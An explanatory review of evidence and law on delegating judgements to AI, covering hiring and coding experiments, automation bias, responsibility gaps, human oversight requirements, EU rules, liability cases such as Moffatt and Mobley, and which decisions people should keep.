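The evidence on delegating judgements to AI is better for hiring than for strategy because a few recruitment firms handle enough applicants for a proper trial. For *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) worked with a firm that fills entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines. They randomly assigned applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. All applicants then took a test of language and analytical skills. The AI only gathered information through interviews, and human recruiters decided whether to offer each applicant a job.

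*From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI recruitment, reports that the main comparison covers 53,660 applications. Of the applicants assigned to the AI, 9.73 percent received an offer, compared with 8.70 percent of those assigned to a person. The applicants assigned to the AI were also 18 percent more likely to start the job and 17 percent more likely to stay at least a month. The firm's recruiters had predicted that the AI would do worse.

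Recruiters scored the AI's interviews higher, mainly by giving medium scores where they might have given low ones. This could mean they had become more lenient, but the extra offers don't seem to have gone to weaker applicants. If they had, job starts and retention should have risen by less than offers did, and both rose by more. In the 2026 version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel add that the productivity of the people hired did not decline.

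They attribute the improvement to more consistent interviews that drew out more relevant information. Separating interviewing from judging may also have helped. Recruiters who interviewed applicants themselves reviewed only their own interviews, while those who assessed the AI's interviews reviewed someone else's. To tell the two effects apart, the firm would need a third group, in which one recruiter conducts the interview and another assesses it.

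The AI interviewer also had drawbacks. Five percent of applicants ended the interview because they didn't want to talk to an AI, and another 7 percent had technical problems. eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer* reports that recruiters took about twice as long to review the AI's interviews. Yet 78 percent of applicants who had a choice picked the AI, and those it interviewed were about half as likely to report gender discrimination. The results come from one firm and one kind of job. After the study, Jabarian took an unpaid advisory post at the firm.

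Companies can also use an AI interview as an extra screening stage. *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments on the recruitment platform micro1, which employs two of the four researchers. In the first, 1,108 applicants for technical jobs completed an AI interview, but only some recruiters saw the report on it. A hiring manager then interviewed everyone the recruiters shortlisted, without knowing which recruiters had seen the report. Of the applicants chosen with the report, 46 percent passed, compared with 29 percent of those chosen without it.

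The true difference could plausibly be from about 1 to 34 percentage points. In the second experiment, which used a full hiring process and 34,493 applications, the gap was 20 points, but the estimate was too uncertain to rule out zero. Passing an interview also reflects only a manager's opinion, and Aka and colleagues could not observe how well people did the job.

The report may help partly because about 21 percent of those who completed the interview in the second experiment had listed a required skill in which the AI found no ability at all. An independent expert who checked 60 recorded interviews agreed with 96 percent of the AI's classifications of whether a person had shown any ability. But three quarters of the applicants invited to the 30-to-40-minute interview never completed it. Another experiment that Aka and colleagues cite found that such a requirement put off the best-qualified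 applicants and women most, a loss that an employer will not notice if it measures only the applicants who remain.

### A better tool and a less careful recruiter

The Philippine firm kept people in charge of the final decision, which helps only if they are attentive. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* tested whether a more accurate AI makes people less attentive, in an experiment with 181 professional recruiters. Each recruiter assessed 44 résumés for a software job with recommendations from a perfect, a good or a weaker AI, or with none, and knew which kind of help to expect. The résumés described real people who had taken an international maths test, and the recruiters had to judge only their mathematical ability. Their judgements could therefore be checked against the test results, whereas ordinary hiring has no such measure.

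Recruiters with better AI were less accurate than those with weaker AI, who spent more time on each résumé and were less likely to accept the AI's recommendation automatically. Experienced recruiters accounted for most of the difference, so experience did not protect against automation bias.

Dell’Acqua explains this with a simple model. A right decision is worth 1 to the recruiter, and reading a résumé carefully costs her an effort C but always reveals the right answer. Reading therefore gives her 1 − C. If the AI leaves her with a probability P that the candidate is good, following it gives her the larger of P and 1 − P. She reads only when

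C < P < 1 − C

Suppose C is 0.1. If a weak AI gives a candidate a 70 percent chance of being good, the recruiter reads the résumé and gets the answer right. If a better AI gives a 95 percent chance, she saves effort by following it without reading the résumé, and is wrong one time in 20. The employer therefore gets more mistakes with the better AI.

The example depends on how good careful reading is. If it revealed the right answer only 85 percent of the time, the recruiter would still read when the AI gave its answer a 70 percent chance of being right, since 0.85 − 0.1 is more than 0.7. She would then be wrong 15 percent of the time, and the employer would do better with the strong AI that she follows blindly. A company shouldn't buy a worse tool to keep its staff attentive unless it knows that they can correct the tool's mistakes. For most jobs it can't know this, because it has no equivalent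 of the maths test to compare with.

### Advice for managers

Advice on running a business is harder to evaluate because a manager can use it in many ways. Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024), in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, gave a random group of 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs a business assistant built on GPT-4. They measured revenues and profits, a much stronger test than a grader's opinion. The published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, found no clear effect on average.

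That average may combine two opposite effects. In an earlier version of the paper, Otis and colleagues estimate that businesses that had been doing well before the experiment did just over 15 percent better with the assistant, while those that had been doing badly did about 8 percent worse. The two groups asked similar questions and received similar advice, but they differed in which suggestions they chose and how they carried them out. For example, a café owner might receive five sensible ideas, including a price cut and longer opening hours. She needs help choosing among them, because if her margins are already thin, the price cut could ruin her business.

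Estimates for subgroups are less reliable than the overall result, so companies shouldn't plan around the exact percentages. But the experiment suggests that a company that gives all its branch managers the same assistant and looks only at the average effect could miss differences in how it affects them.

There is less evidence on investment and strategy. Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders (2025), in *Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions*, asked more than 300 managers to forecast the price of Nvidia's shares a month later. Some consulted ChatGPT and others talked to colleagues before revising their forecasts. The ChatGPT users became more optimistic and more confident, and their forecasts were worse. But everyone forecast the same share price for the same month, and if the price had jumped, the optimists' forecasts might have been more accurate. The experiment is therefore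 better evidence that ChatGPT changed people's confidence than that it made them worse investors.

Csaszar, Ketkar and Kim (2024) report a more favourable result in *Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Decision-Making*. They found that language models evaluated start-up plans about as well as investors did. But investors often back companies that fail, so matching them is a weak standard.

### When people can't review everything

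A company that keeps people in charge of approval also has to give them time to review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a business software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling accepted pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues normally review before it takes effect.

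The company reached its target in ten months. Developers produced 44.3 pull requests a month in April 2026, compared with 21.2 in early 2025. Some of this increase may have had causes other than AI. The researchers' main estimate is that AI raised an individual developer's output by about 46 percent. The changes also became larger, so developers hadn't simply split their work into smaller pieces.

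Review did not keep up:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Total pull requests (early 2025 = 1) | 1 | 3.1 |
| People reviewing (early 2025 = 1) | 1 | 1.5 |
| Share that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share on which a reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Share that an AI system reviewed | 19% | 84% |

The number of changes rose to 3.1 times its earlier level. People commented on more changes than before, even though the share with comments fell from 39 percent to 21 percent. But the number of changes that no person reviewed rose about ninefold, as their share grew from 11 percent to 32 percent.

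This choice may have been reasonable. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, and He and colleagues found no sign of a sudden drop in quality. They caution that these measures could miss security holes or code that will be hard to maintain in three years. The company also had unusually generous AI budgets and many new programs, where the gains were largest, so other firms would probably gain less. The company's target counted only accepted changes, so it did not measure whether anyone had reviewed them.

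Open-source projects, where anyone can propose code changes, show a similar pattern. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that most pull requests that people made with AI were closed without an explicit review. Those from contributors with little responsibility for the existing code were approved faster than those from core members, although they seem to need more checking.

### Deloitte's false references

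In 2025 the consulting firm Deloitte failed to catch invented sources in its own report for Australia's employment department. The department had paid it about 440,000 Australian dollars to review the system that penalises welfare recipients who miss their obligations. After the department published the report, Chris Rudge, a researcher at the University of Sydney, noticed that it credited one of his colleagues with a book that didn't exist. The report also cited other nonexistent works and contained an invented quotation from a court judgment.

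According to the Associated Press, Deloitte agreed to repay the final instalment of its fee. The corrected version of its report, published in October, disclosed that the firm had used GPT-4o. It listed 127 sources, down from 141 in the original.

Confirming that a source exists takes perhaps three minutes, so one person could have checked all 141 in a day. Both Deloitte and the department could have done this before publication. Each may have assumed that the other's checks were enough, or that a firm of Deloitte's reputation wouldn't cite a book that didn't exist.

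The department said the recommendations had not changed. That is possible, since consultants may reach a conclusion first and look for references afterwards. But a client pays for a review partly to learn what the evidence supports, and removing false sources doesn't show that the remaining ones support the same conclusions.

### Who has the right to decide

Surveys of other companies, like the figure for health insurers, show how many use AI but not how much they let it decide. Aka and colleagues cite research in which more than 90 percent of employers had adopted some form of AI-assisted hiring. In McKinsey's *The State of AI in 2025*, 88 percent of respondents reported regular use of AI in at least one part of their organisation, but only 39 percent estimated that AI had any effect on the organisation's operating profit.

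For a closer look at how firms divide decisions, MIT CISR interviewed 27 executives at nine companies in 2025 and 2026. Its researchers sort decisions by ambiguity, meaning how far the data leaves room for different answers, and by risk. Their examples come from One NZ, a telecommunications company in New Zealand with more than 50 AI agents:

| | Low risk | High risk |
|---|---|---|
| Low ambiguity | Routine: automate, and watch for patterns of error (choosing customers for a marketing campaign) | Consequential: let AI act within limits, and have people handle exceptions (upgrading a customer's plan) |
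| High ambiguity | Exploratory: let staff experiment with AI (ideas for a campaign) | Strategic: people decide with the help of AI analysis (balancing demand and capacity in the network) |

Before One NZ puts an AI agent into use, it requires a named manager to take responsibility for the agent's results. For an agent that reconciles financial records, this was the chief financial officer. The company tries new agents on small groups of customers, which lets it find some mistakes before they affect everyone. Marketing staff still review the customer groups an agent selects, though the company may give the agent more freedom as confidence in it grows.

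These arrangements are sensible, but the evidence that they work comes from the company itself. One NZ reports that its agents resolve more than 60 percent of the questions customers ask in its app. Depending on how the company defines "resolve", that figure might include questions from customers who gave up after a wrong answer. MIT CISR predicts that firms will move faster and reduce risk if they assign decisions well, but its interviews did not compare such firms with those that don't.

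The two dimensions also leave out how soon a company discovers its mistakes. One NZ decided it must never quote a customer the wrong price, and it can check every price an agent quotes against its price list the same day. An employer could adopt an equally strict rule against rejecting the best applicant, but it would have no such list to check its rejections against.

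## Who answers for a delegated judgement that proves wrong?

One NZ names a manager to answer for each AI agent before the agent starts work. Where nobody has done this, people have to assign responsibility after something goes wrong. Courts have mostly held the organisation that used the system responsible, and new laws make it easier to claim against the company that built it. But the public often blames the employee who works most directly with the system, and fear of blame can make that employee's judgement worse.

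### Four questions about one mistake

Suppose a hospital's software marks a brain scan as normal. A radiologist with 90 other scans to read agrees after a quick look, and the patient later collapses from a bleed that was visible on the scan. Asking who is responsible could mean any of four things:

- Who caused the harm? The radiologist, the software's developers and the manager who set her workload all contributed.
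- Who is to blame? Only someone who did wrong, for example by rushing a scan that she had time to read properly.
- Who has to explain? The hospital owes the patient an account of what happened, even if nobody did wrong.
- Who has to pay? Possibly the hospital's insurer, which had nothing to do with the scan.

*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025) separates cause from blame with the example of a scientist who drops a tube of poison and kills her colleagues. She causes their deaths whether she drops the tube on purpose or stumbles because a fly gets in her eye, but she is to blame only if she drops it on purpose.

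Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) point out in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* that public agencies owe citizens reasons for their decisions. If an agency buys its AI system from a private company, the people who made the important choices may work at that company, where citizens can't question them.

### Can a machine cause harm for which nobody is to blame?

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that learning machines would do exactly that. His argument runs:

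1. A person is responsible for what a machine does only if she has enough control over it, which includes being able to predict its behaviour.
2. With an ordinary machine, somebody has this control. The manual tells the operator what the machine will do, so she is responsible if it works as described, and the manufacturer is responsible if it doesn't.
3. A learning machine changes its behaviour while people are using it, so neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict what it will do.
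4. Some of the harm it causes is therefore nobody's responsibility.
5. People will not give up such machines, because simpler ones can't do the same work.

One of Matthias's examples is a system that looks for lung cancer in tissue samples. Its developers made it very unlikely to miss a cancer, which meant accepting more false alarms. Matthias thinks it would be unjust to hold them responsible for a false alarm, since they did the best they could. A human expert can't check each diagnosis, because the system is meant for rural areas without an experienced pathologist.

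The third step doesn't apply well to many current systems, because developers usually stop training a diagnostic or hiring model before they release it, so it doesn't learn from the cases it handles. But its users still can't predict which of its answers will be wrong. Matthias adds that knowing how often a machine fails doesn't settle who is responsible, because a statistic is no guarantee against errors.

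*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* rejects the first step. Suppose a driver who knows he has epilepsy has a seizure at the wheel and injures a cyclist. He has no control over the car at that moment, but he is still responsible because he knew the risk and chose to drive. Similarly, a person who uses an AI system knowing the kinds of mistakes it can make is responsible for them, even if she can't predict when they will happen.

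This reply is convincing for the cancer system. Its developers couldn't know which patients would get a false alarm, but they knew that some would, so it is reasonable to ask them to defend the trade-off. It may well have been the right one, in which case they should still explain it but aren't to blame.

According to the chapter, a gap in responsibility may still remain if nobody could have foreseen the harm. But ignorance doesn't excuse people who should have known better, such as a driver who says she had never heard of the rule about red lights. So a hospital that skipped a silent test can't call a fault unforeseeable if the test would have revealed it.

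Santoni de Sio and Mecacci doubt that learning machines created the problem of harm that is hard to blame on anyone. Companies and government departments have long caused such harm because so many people played a part in it. When the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized off Belgium in 1987, killing nearly 200 people, one crew member had left the doors open, another had not checked them, and the designers had made the ship unstable. An AI system involves even more people, and its opacity gives each of them a better excuse. If people can regularly escape blame, they have less reason to be careful.

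In *AI and Responsibility*, Kiener argues that AI leaves too many people responsible for a harm, rather than too few. He starts from the philosopher Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. Nobody should blame the driver, but it would be appalling if he shrugged and said the death had nothing to do with him. He owes the parents an account of what happened. Kiener thinks a person has to answer for a harm if she helped cause it and had a duty to guard against that kind of harm, even if she took every reasonable precaution.

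Many people meet this condition when an AI system fails. In one of Kiener's examples, Carol writes software that makes a car speed up when fog seems to clear, and Dan, the owner, fits tyres that save fuel but have less grip. The car skids and crashes, though neither choice alone would have caused the crash. Both owe the victims an explanation, and the testers and safety consultants may owe one too.

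Kiener's account shows convincingly that "the algorithm did it" is not an acceptable answer. But it may be little comfort to a victim who hears from six people that they did their best, because a duty to explain does not include a duty to pay. The law can require payment without finding anyone to blame, as the European rules on defective products described below do.

### The person nearest the machine

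When it is unclear who is responsible for a failure, people usually blame someone anyway. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how blame can fall on a person who had little control over an automated system. A car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash, and the human operator similarly protects the technology's reputation by absorbing the blame.

In 2009 ice blocked the speed sensors of an Air France jet over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected, leaving the pilots to fly by hand. One of them raised the nose, and the plane stalled. Its angle to the oncoming air soon became so steep that the computer treated the sensor readings as invalid, and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the warning started again. The plane hit the sea less than five minutes after the sensors froze, killing all 228 people on board.

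American news reports concentrated on the pilots' confusion and gave much less attention to the sensors, which Airbus had already begun to replace on that model because of icing problems. The pilots made a fatal mistake, but two of the three had spent most of their careers monitoring automated Airbus planes, and then had seconds to take over in an emergency. Elish notes that US aviation rules still make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft, although the software does most of the flying.

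She also applies the idea to the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The car's software failed to recognise the woman, and the Volvo's own emergency braking did not work while Uber's software was driving. Within days, the local police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

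Federal investigators found that this driver had been looking at her phone for much of the trip, so she was at least partly to blame. They also criticised Uber for doing too little to make sure its drivers paid attention. Elish's idea is most useful as a reason to look for other people who had control, but it shouldn't excuse every operator.

Operators don't always take the blame. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents, and the press blamed the computer. Elish points out that the operators couldn't see the fault, and that the public heard about the accidents only after months of investigation. Blame seems more likely to fall on operators if they could see that something was wrong and the public hears about the accident before investigators have done their work. But Elish chose a few famous accidents to explain her idea,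 so we can't tell from them how common the pattern is.

If a claims handler approves three hundred AI recommendations a day and one of them turns out to be unlawful, her employer can point out that a person approved it.

### Does a human reviewer protect anyone?

Lawmakers often respond to these worries by requiring a person to review what the system does. Spatola (2026) observes in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* that a human in the loop is becoming the standard safeguard for AI in American government.

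*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 such policies and finds two flaws. The policies assume that people can oversee algorithms effectively, although the evidence suggests that they can't. This assumption also makes faulty tools seem acceptable. By promising that an official will have the final say, an agency can adopt an algorithm it could not otherwise defend. If the algorithm then does harm, the agency and the vendor can blame the official.

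In the *Loomis* case, the Wisconsin Supreme Court accepted the use of a risk score calculated by a secret method, partly because the judge had given other reasons for the sentence, although nobody could check how much the score had influenced him.

Green would shift the burden of proof to the agency that wants to use an algorithm. Before adopting one, the agency would have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that its staff can do the planned oversight. The public would then review the agency's case and could reject it.

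Some evidence suggests that oversight can work. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied call workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. A technical fault had caused their software to display some wrong risk scores. The workers were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even though overruling it could require a supervisor's approval. They had heard the call and could look up the family's records, so they could compare the score with other information.

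A reviewer also gives people someone to appeal to and can stop a system that has started to fail everywhere at once. These reasons for keeping people involved still hold despite Green's argument. But the argument does show that a reviewer's presence is no evidence of safety, especially since review can make a good system less accurate.

For review to be real, the reviewer needs five things:

- **Time.** ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the US insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 claims over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the report and said that the process did not deny anyone care. Whatever its purpose, nobody can assess a medical claim in that time.
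- **Information.** She has to see the evidence itself, as the call workers did, and not only the system's summary of it.
- **Competence.** She must be able to judge the case without the system, and know what kinds of mistakes it tends to make.
- **Authority.** She must be able to change the result herself, without first persuading someone who has never seen the case.
- **No penalty for using that authority.** According to a 2023 investigation by STAT, a UnitedHealth subsidiary told staff to keep patients' stays in rehabilitation within 1 percent of the length an algorithm had predicted. UnitedHealth said that it did not use the tool to decide coverage. An employee with such a target can disagree with the algorithm only by risking her job.

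An organisation can test whether its reviewers meet these conditions by putting some of the system's past mistakes back in their queue and counting how many they catch. If the reviewers catch almost none, the organisation should stop calling the arrangement human review.

### What European law requires

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions that a computer makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. An organisation can make such decisions only if a contract requires it, a law allows it or the person explicitly consents. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person give their side, contest the result and ask for a human to step in. European regulators have warned that an organisation can't avoid the article by adding human involvement that is just a "token gesture".

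In December 2023, the EU's highest court closed another loophole in the article. A bank had refused a German woman a loan after SCHUFA, a credit agency, gave her a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated scores and that the bank made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, neither company would have had to answer fully, because the bank could not explain a score it had not calculated and the agency could say it had decided nothing.

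The *SCHUFA* ruling matters beyond credit because it depends on how much a score influences the outcome, not on who formally signs the decision. A company that sells scores for job applicants could be making decisions about them if employers nearly always reject those with low scores. The ruling does not apply if employers really weigh the score against other evidence. An applicant who sees only a rejection may find it difficult to prove which happened.

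In February 2025 the same court ruled on what people are entitled to learn about such a decision. A phone company in Austria had refused a customer a contract costing about 10 euros a month because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The court held that she was entitled to an understandable explanation of which data the check had used and how. This could be an account of how different data would have changed the result, for example that she would have passed if she had lived at her address for two years, but a complicated formula would not be enough. If a company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, a regulator or court has to see the information and weigh both sides' interests.

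Such an explanation describes only the model, but it can help a customer find a wrong address or a debt she has already paid.

The EU's AI Act goes further than the GDPR on oversight. It sets rules for "high-risk" systems, which include many of those used in hiring, lending, education and courts. Developers must design these systems so that people can understand their limits, override them and stop them. Organisations that use them must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. These rules cover much of the list above, though the Act doesn't specify how long a reviewer should spend on each case. Developers must also help overseers stay aware of automation bias. This may achieve little, because telling people to be more sceptical can make them reject good advice too.

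These duties do not yet apply. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law has delayed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems in areas such as hiring and credit, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Until the duties apply, a rejected applicant has to rely mainly on the GDPR and discrimination law.

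The new Product Liability Directive determines who has to pay when a defective product injures someone. It covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026, and it treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused her injury, but not that anyone was careless. Proving a defect and its effect can be very hard with AI, so a court can order the company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the company refuses. It can also presume one if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and a defect is likely. A company can remain liable for a defect that arises later from an update, or from what the system has learned, if the system is still under its control.

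For injuries, this addresses much of Matthias's worry about machines that change after they are sold, because a manufacturer may have to pay even if nobody could fairly blame its engineers. A patient whose cancer the software missed may have a claim, for example. But the directive covers only death, injury, damaged property and lost data, so it gives no claim to someone whom an AI system wrongly rejected for a job or a loan.

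### What North American courts and legislators have decided

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot had told a customer, as though the chatbot were a separate legal person. The chatbot had told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, that he could buy a ticket at once and claim the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days. Air Canada refused the refund because another page of its website said that the discount could not be claimed after travel.

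A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected this and ordered the airline to pay about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees. It saw no reason why Moffatt should have known that one part of the website was more reliable than another. The decision does not bind other courts, but its reasoning is hard to fault, because the airline chose the chatbot and could test it, while the customer could do neither.

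*Mobley v. Workday* concerns whether the company that supplied the software should also be held responsible. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's recruitment software and received only rejections. One arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. He sued Workday, rather than the employers, for discrimination.

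Workday replied that employers make the decisions. In July 2024 a federal judge in California let the case continue on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent. She reasoned that if employers had handed the screening of applicants to Workday's software, the law should treat this like handing it to a person. In May 2025 she provisionally allowed other applicants aged 40 or over to join the plaintiff's age discrimination claim. The group could be very large, since Workday had told the court that employers using its software rejected 1.1 billion applications in the relevant period.

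These rulings let the claims proceed but do not establish that the software discriminated, which Workday denies. They already matter to employers and vendors, because a contract that leaves every decision to the employer may not protect a vendor whose software rejects applicants.

In health insurance, California has since January 2025 allowed only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the medical question, to refuse, delay or change care on the grounds that the care is not medically necessary. An AI system may help with the decision, but it must take account of the patient's own history instead of relying only on data about groups.

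The rule makes it clear who has to answer for a refusal, but it doesn't ensure that this person reviews the case carefully. Doctors had also signed the Cigna refusals that reportedly took 1.2 seconds each, so a regulator enforcing the rule should ask for records of how long reviews take and how often the physician disagrees with the software.

### When a jury compares a doctor with a machine

A doctor who overrules an AI system also has to consider how her decision would look in court. *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues, 2025) asked 1,334 American adults to act as jurors in a written case about a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or lung cancer. The radiologist's mistake stayed the same while the information about AI varied.

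| Information about AI | Sided with the patient: brain bleed | Sided with the patient: lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist used no AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| The AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| The AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| The AI found it, but half its alarms are false | 48.8% | 73.1% |

Jurors judged the radiologist much more harshly when the AI had found what she missed. Telling them about the AI's false alarms removed this effect in the brain bleed case. In the lung cancer case, the effect shrank by so little that the change could have been due to chance.

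In a later experiment by some of the same researchers, jurors considered a case in which an AI had flagged a brain bleed and the radiologist had dismissed it. About three quarters sided with the patient if the radiologist had looked at the scan only once, together with the AI's result. A little over half did so if the radiologist had first read the scan alone and then looked again with the AI's result. Forming an opinion before seeing the AI's result may therefore protect radiologists in court as well as reduce over-reliance.

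In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked 2,000 American adults to judge cases in which a doctor chose a drug dose and the patient came to harm. When the AI had recommended the standard dose, participants judged doctors who accepted its advice more favourably than those who rejected it. When it had recommended an unusual dose, doctors who rejected the advice and gave the standard dose got no similar protection. This is worrying because giving standard care has traditionally been a doctor's best defence.

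Real juries hear expert witnesses and discuss the case for days, so the percentages could be quite different in a courtroom. These experiments also describe only patients who were harmed. Lawsuits likewise involve only those patients, which explains how liability can distort a doctor's decisions.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an AI system flags a lung spot in each of 100 patients, and the radiologist correctly believes that only two of the spots are cancer. If she follows the system and orders 100 biopsies, she finds both cancers at once, but the biopsies collapse a lung in 15 patients. If she instead orders another scan in three months, she finds both cancers a little later and spares nearly all the other patients a biopsy. The second plan may well be better for the patients as a group.

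Overruling the AI is riskier for the doctor than ordering the biopsies. Few of the 15 patients with collapsed lungs would sue, because they had accepted a known risk of a procedure that the AI's result seemed to justify. But either of the two patients with cancer could show a jury the alert that she overruled. She therefore has a reason to order all 100 biopsies even though she thinks 98 of them are unnecessary, and a hospital that counts only missed cancers would see nothing wrong.

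Hospitals can reduce this pressure by measuring how often the system's alarms are false and having radiologists record why they dismiss an alarm. A jury could then hear that the radiologist had a reason at the time and that the system often raises false alarms. In the lung cancer case, however, nearly three quarters of the mock jurors sided with the patient even after learning that half the alarms were false.

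## Which judgements should people keep even if the AI is more accurate?

Who is responsible for an AI system's mistakes is a separate question from whether the system should make the judgement at all. Even if a system made fewer mistakes than people do in sentencing offenders, allocating scarce treatment and choosing which staff to dismiss, people would still have strong reasons to keep judgements where they disagree about what counts as a right answer, and judgements that belong to one particular person, such as how much pain to accept in exchange for a longer life. Worries about explanations, shared errors and lost skills are mostly reasons to set up and supervise the system differently.

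### An objection from 1976

In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist, largely by turning what people typed into questions. He was disturbed that some psychiatrists thought such programs could treat patients. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he argued that people ought not to give computers certain tasks, even if computers can do them. He acknowledged that a computer might sometimes decide a court case correctly, but thought it would do so on grounds that nobody should accept. He concluded that people should not give computers tasks that demand wisdom, because no one knew how to make computers wise.

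If wisdom mattered only because it led to correct decisions, a more accurate system would answer Weizenbaum's objection. His claim therefore holds only if there is a reason other than accuracy to prefer a human judge, and it is strong enough to justify the extra mistakes.

### What human decisions cost

Those mistakes can do serious harm. *A Right to a Human Decision* (Huq, 2020) gives the example of Flint, Michigan, which had a highly effective machine-learning tool for finding defective water pipes. In 2018 the city stopped using it under pressure from residents, and the people who then chose which pipes to check were right far less often. Some households probably waited longer for safe water as a result.

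Human judgements also vary in ways that are hard to defend. In *Noise* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein distinguish bias, which pushes judgements in one direction, from noise, which is unwanted variation between judgements that ought to agree. They discuss a study in which 208 US federal judges proposed sentences for the same 16 invented cases. The average sentence was seven years, and two judges picked at random differed by an average of 3.8 years on the same case. Sunstein argues that algorithms can remove noise, because they treat identical facts identically, and may also reduce bias. (A language model may still vary unless its makers remove the randomness from how it selects words.)

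Huq treats the US federal sentencing guidelines as a very simple algorithm. Starting in 2005, the Supreme Court gave judges more freedom to depart from them. Differences between judges' sentences then rose sharply, nearly doubling in some places, and some studies found that racial disparities grew too. Huq concludes that a person facing a flawed system has a better claim to an improved system than to a human decision. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* restates this as a right to better decisions, whether people or machines make them, and suggests that the public's preference for human decisions may fade.

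Solove and Matsumi (2023) argue in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans* that the flaws in human decisions about people don't show that a machine would do better, because these decisions involve special emotional and moral considerations.

### When people disagree about the standard

A system can be more accurate than a person only if there is a correct answer to compare them with. Suppose two patients need the only available kidney. One is 30, has waited a year and would gain 15 years of life. The other is 60, has waited five years and would gain seven. Even if a system predicted these gains perfectly, people who want to save the most years of life would choose the younger patient, and people who think waiting time should count most would choose the older one. Better predictions can't settle this disagreement, because neither side has made a factual mistake.

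Sentencing has the same problem, since people disagree about whether it should mainly punish, deter, protect the public or reform the offender. Researchers can measure noise without settling this by comparing judges' sentences, but to measure bias they would have to know the right sentence. A program that gave every offender seven years would have no noise but would be plainly unjust.

When people disagree about the standard for a judgement, they can settle it in advance and let a system apply it. A public committee could decide how many years of waiting should count as much as one year of life gained, and software could then rank patients by that rule. This would be more open than leaving each surgeon to weigh the two privately. So disagreement about the standard is a reason for people to choose the rule, but not always a reason for a person to decide each case. Rules work less well in sentencing,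 where cases differ in ways that nobody can list beforehand.

Huq accepts much of this. He thinks machines are unsuitable for decisions with an ethical component, including many that courts make, so his case against a right to a human decision is narrower than his title suggests. In 2020 he based this limit on what the technology could do at the time, and today's language models can argue about ethics at length. But a model's well-argued answer doesn't end people's disagreement about an ethical question or give the model's developer the authority to settle it for everyone else.

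### Reasons from someone who can change her mind

Even when the standard is clear, a woman who loses her job may want to hear why from someone who can listen to her reply. The argument for giving her that conversation is that people who hold power over others owe them reasons they can challenge, and that an AI system can't fulfil that duty.

Tasioulas (2023), in *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law*, argues that debates about AI judges focus too much on whether their decisions would follow the law. He thinks it also matters whether a decision can be explained, whether someone answers for it, and whether there is reciprocity between the judge and the person judged. He accepts that these considerations do not settle the matter by themselves. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson, whose article Jotwell reviews, argue that people who judge should be open to judgement themselves, as a human judge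 is and a machine isn't. Stern (2024), in *Commentary on John Tasioulas*, reports a strong belief in most jurisdictions that AI should not replace judges' decisions, at least for now.

In *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, Ebrahimi Afrouzi argues that even if an AI system accurately predicted what a good judge would decide, its output would rest on correlations in legal texts, not on the kind of rationale a valid ruling needs. This goes too far as a description of language models, which sometimes reach answers through intermediate steps. But a litigant usually can't tell whether the reasons a model gives are the ones that produced its answer.

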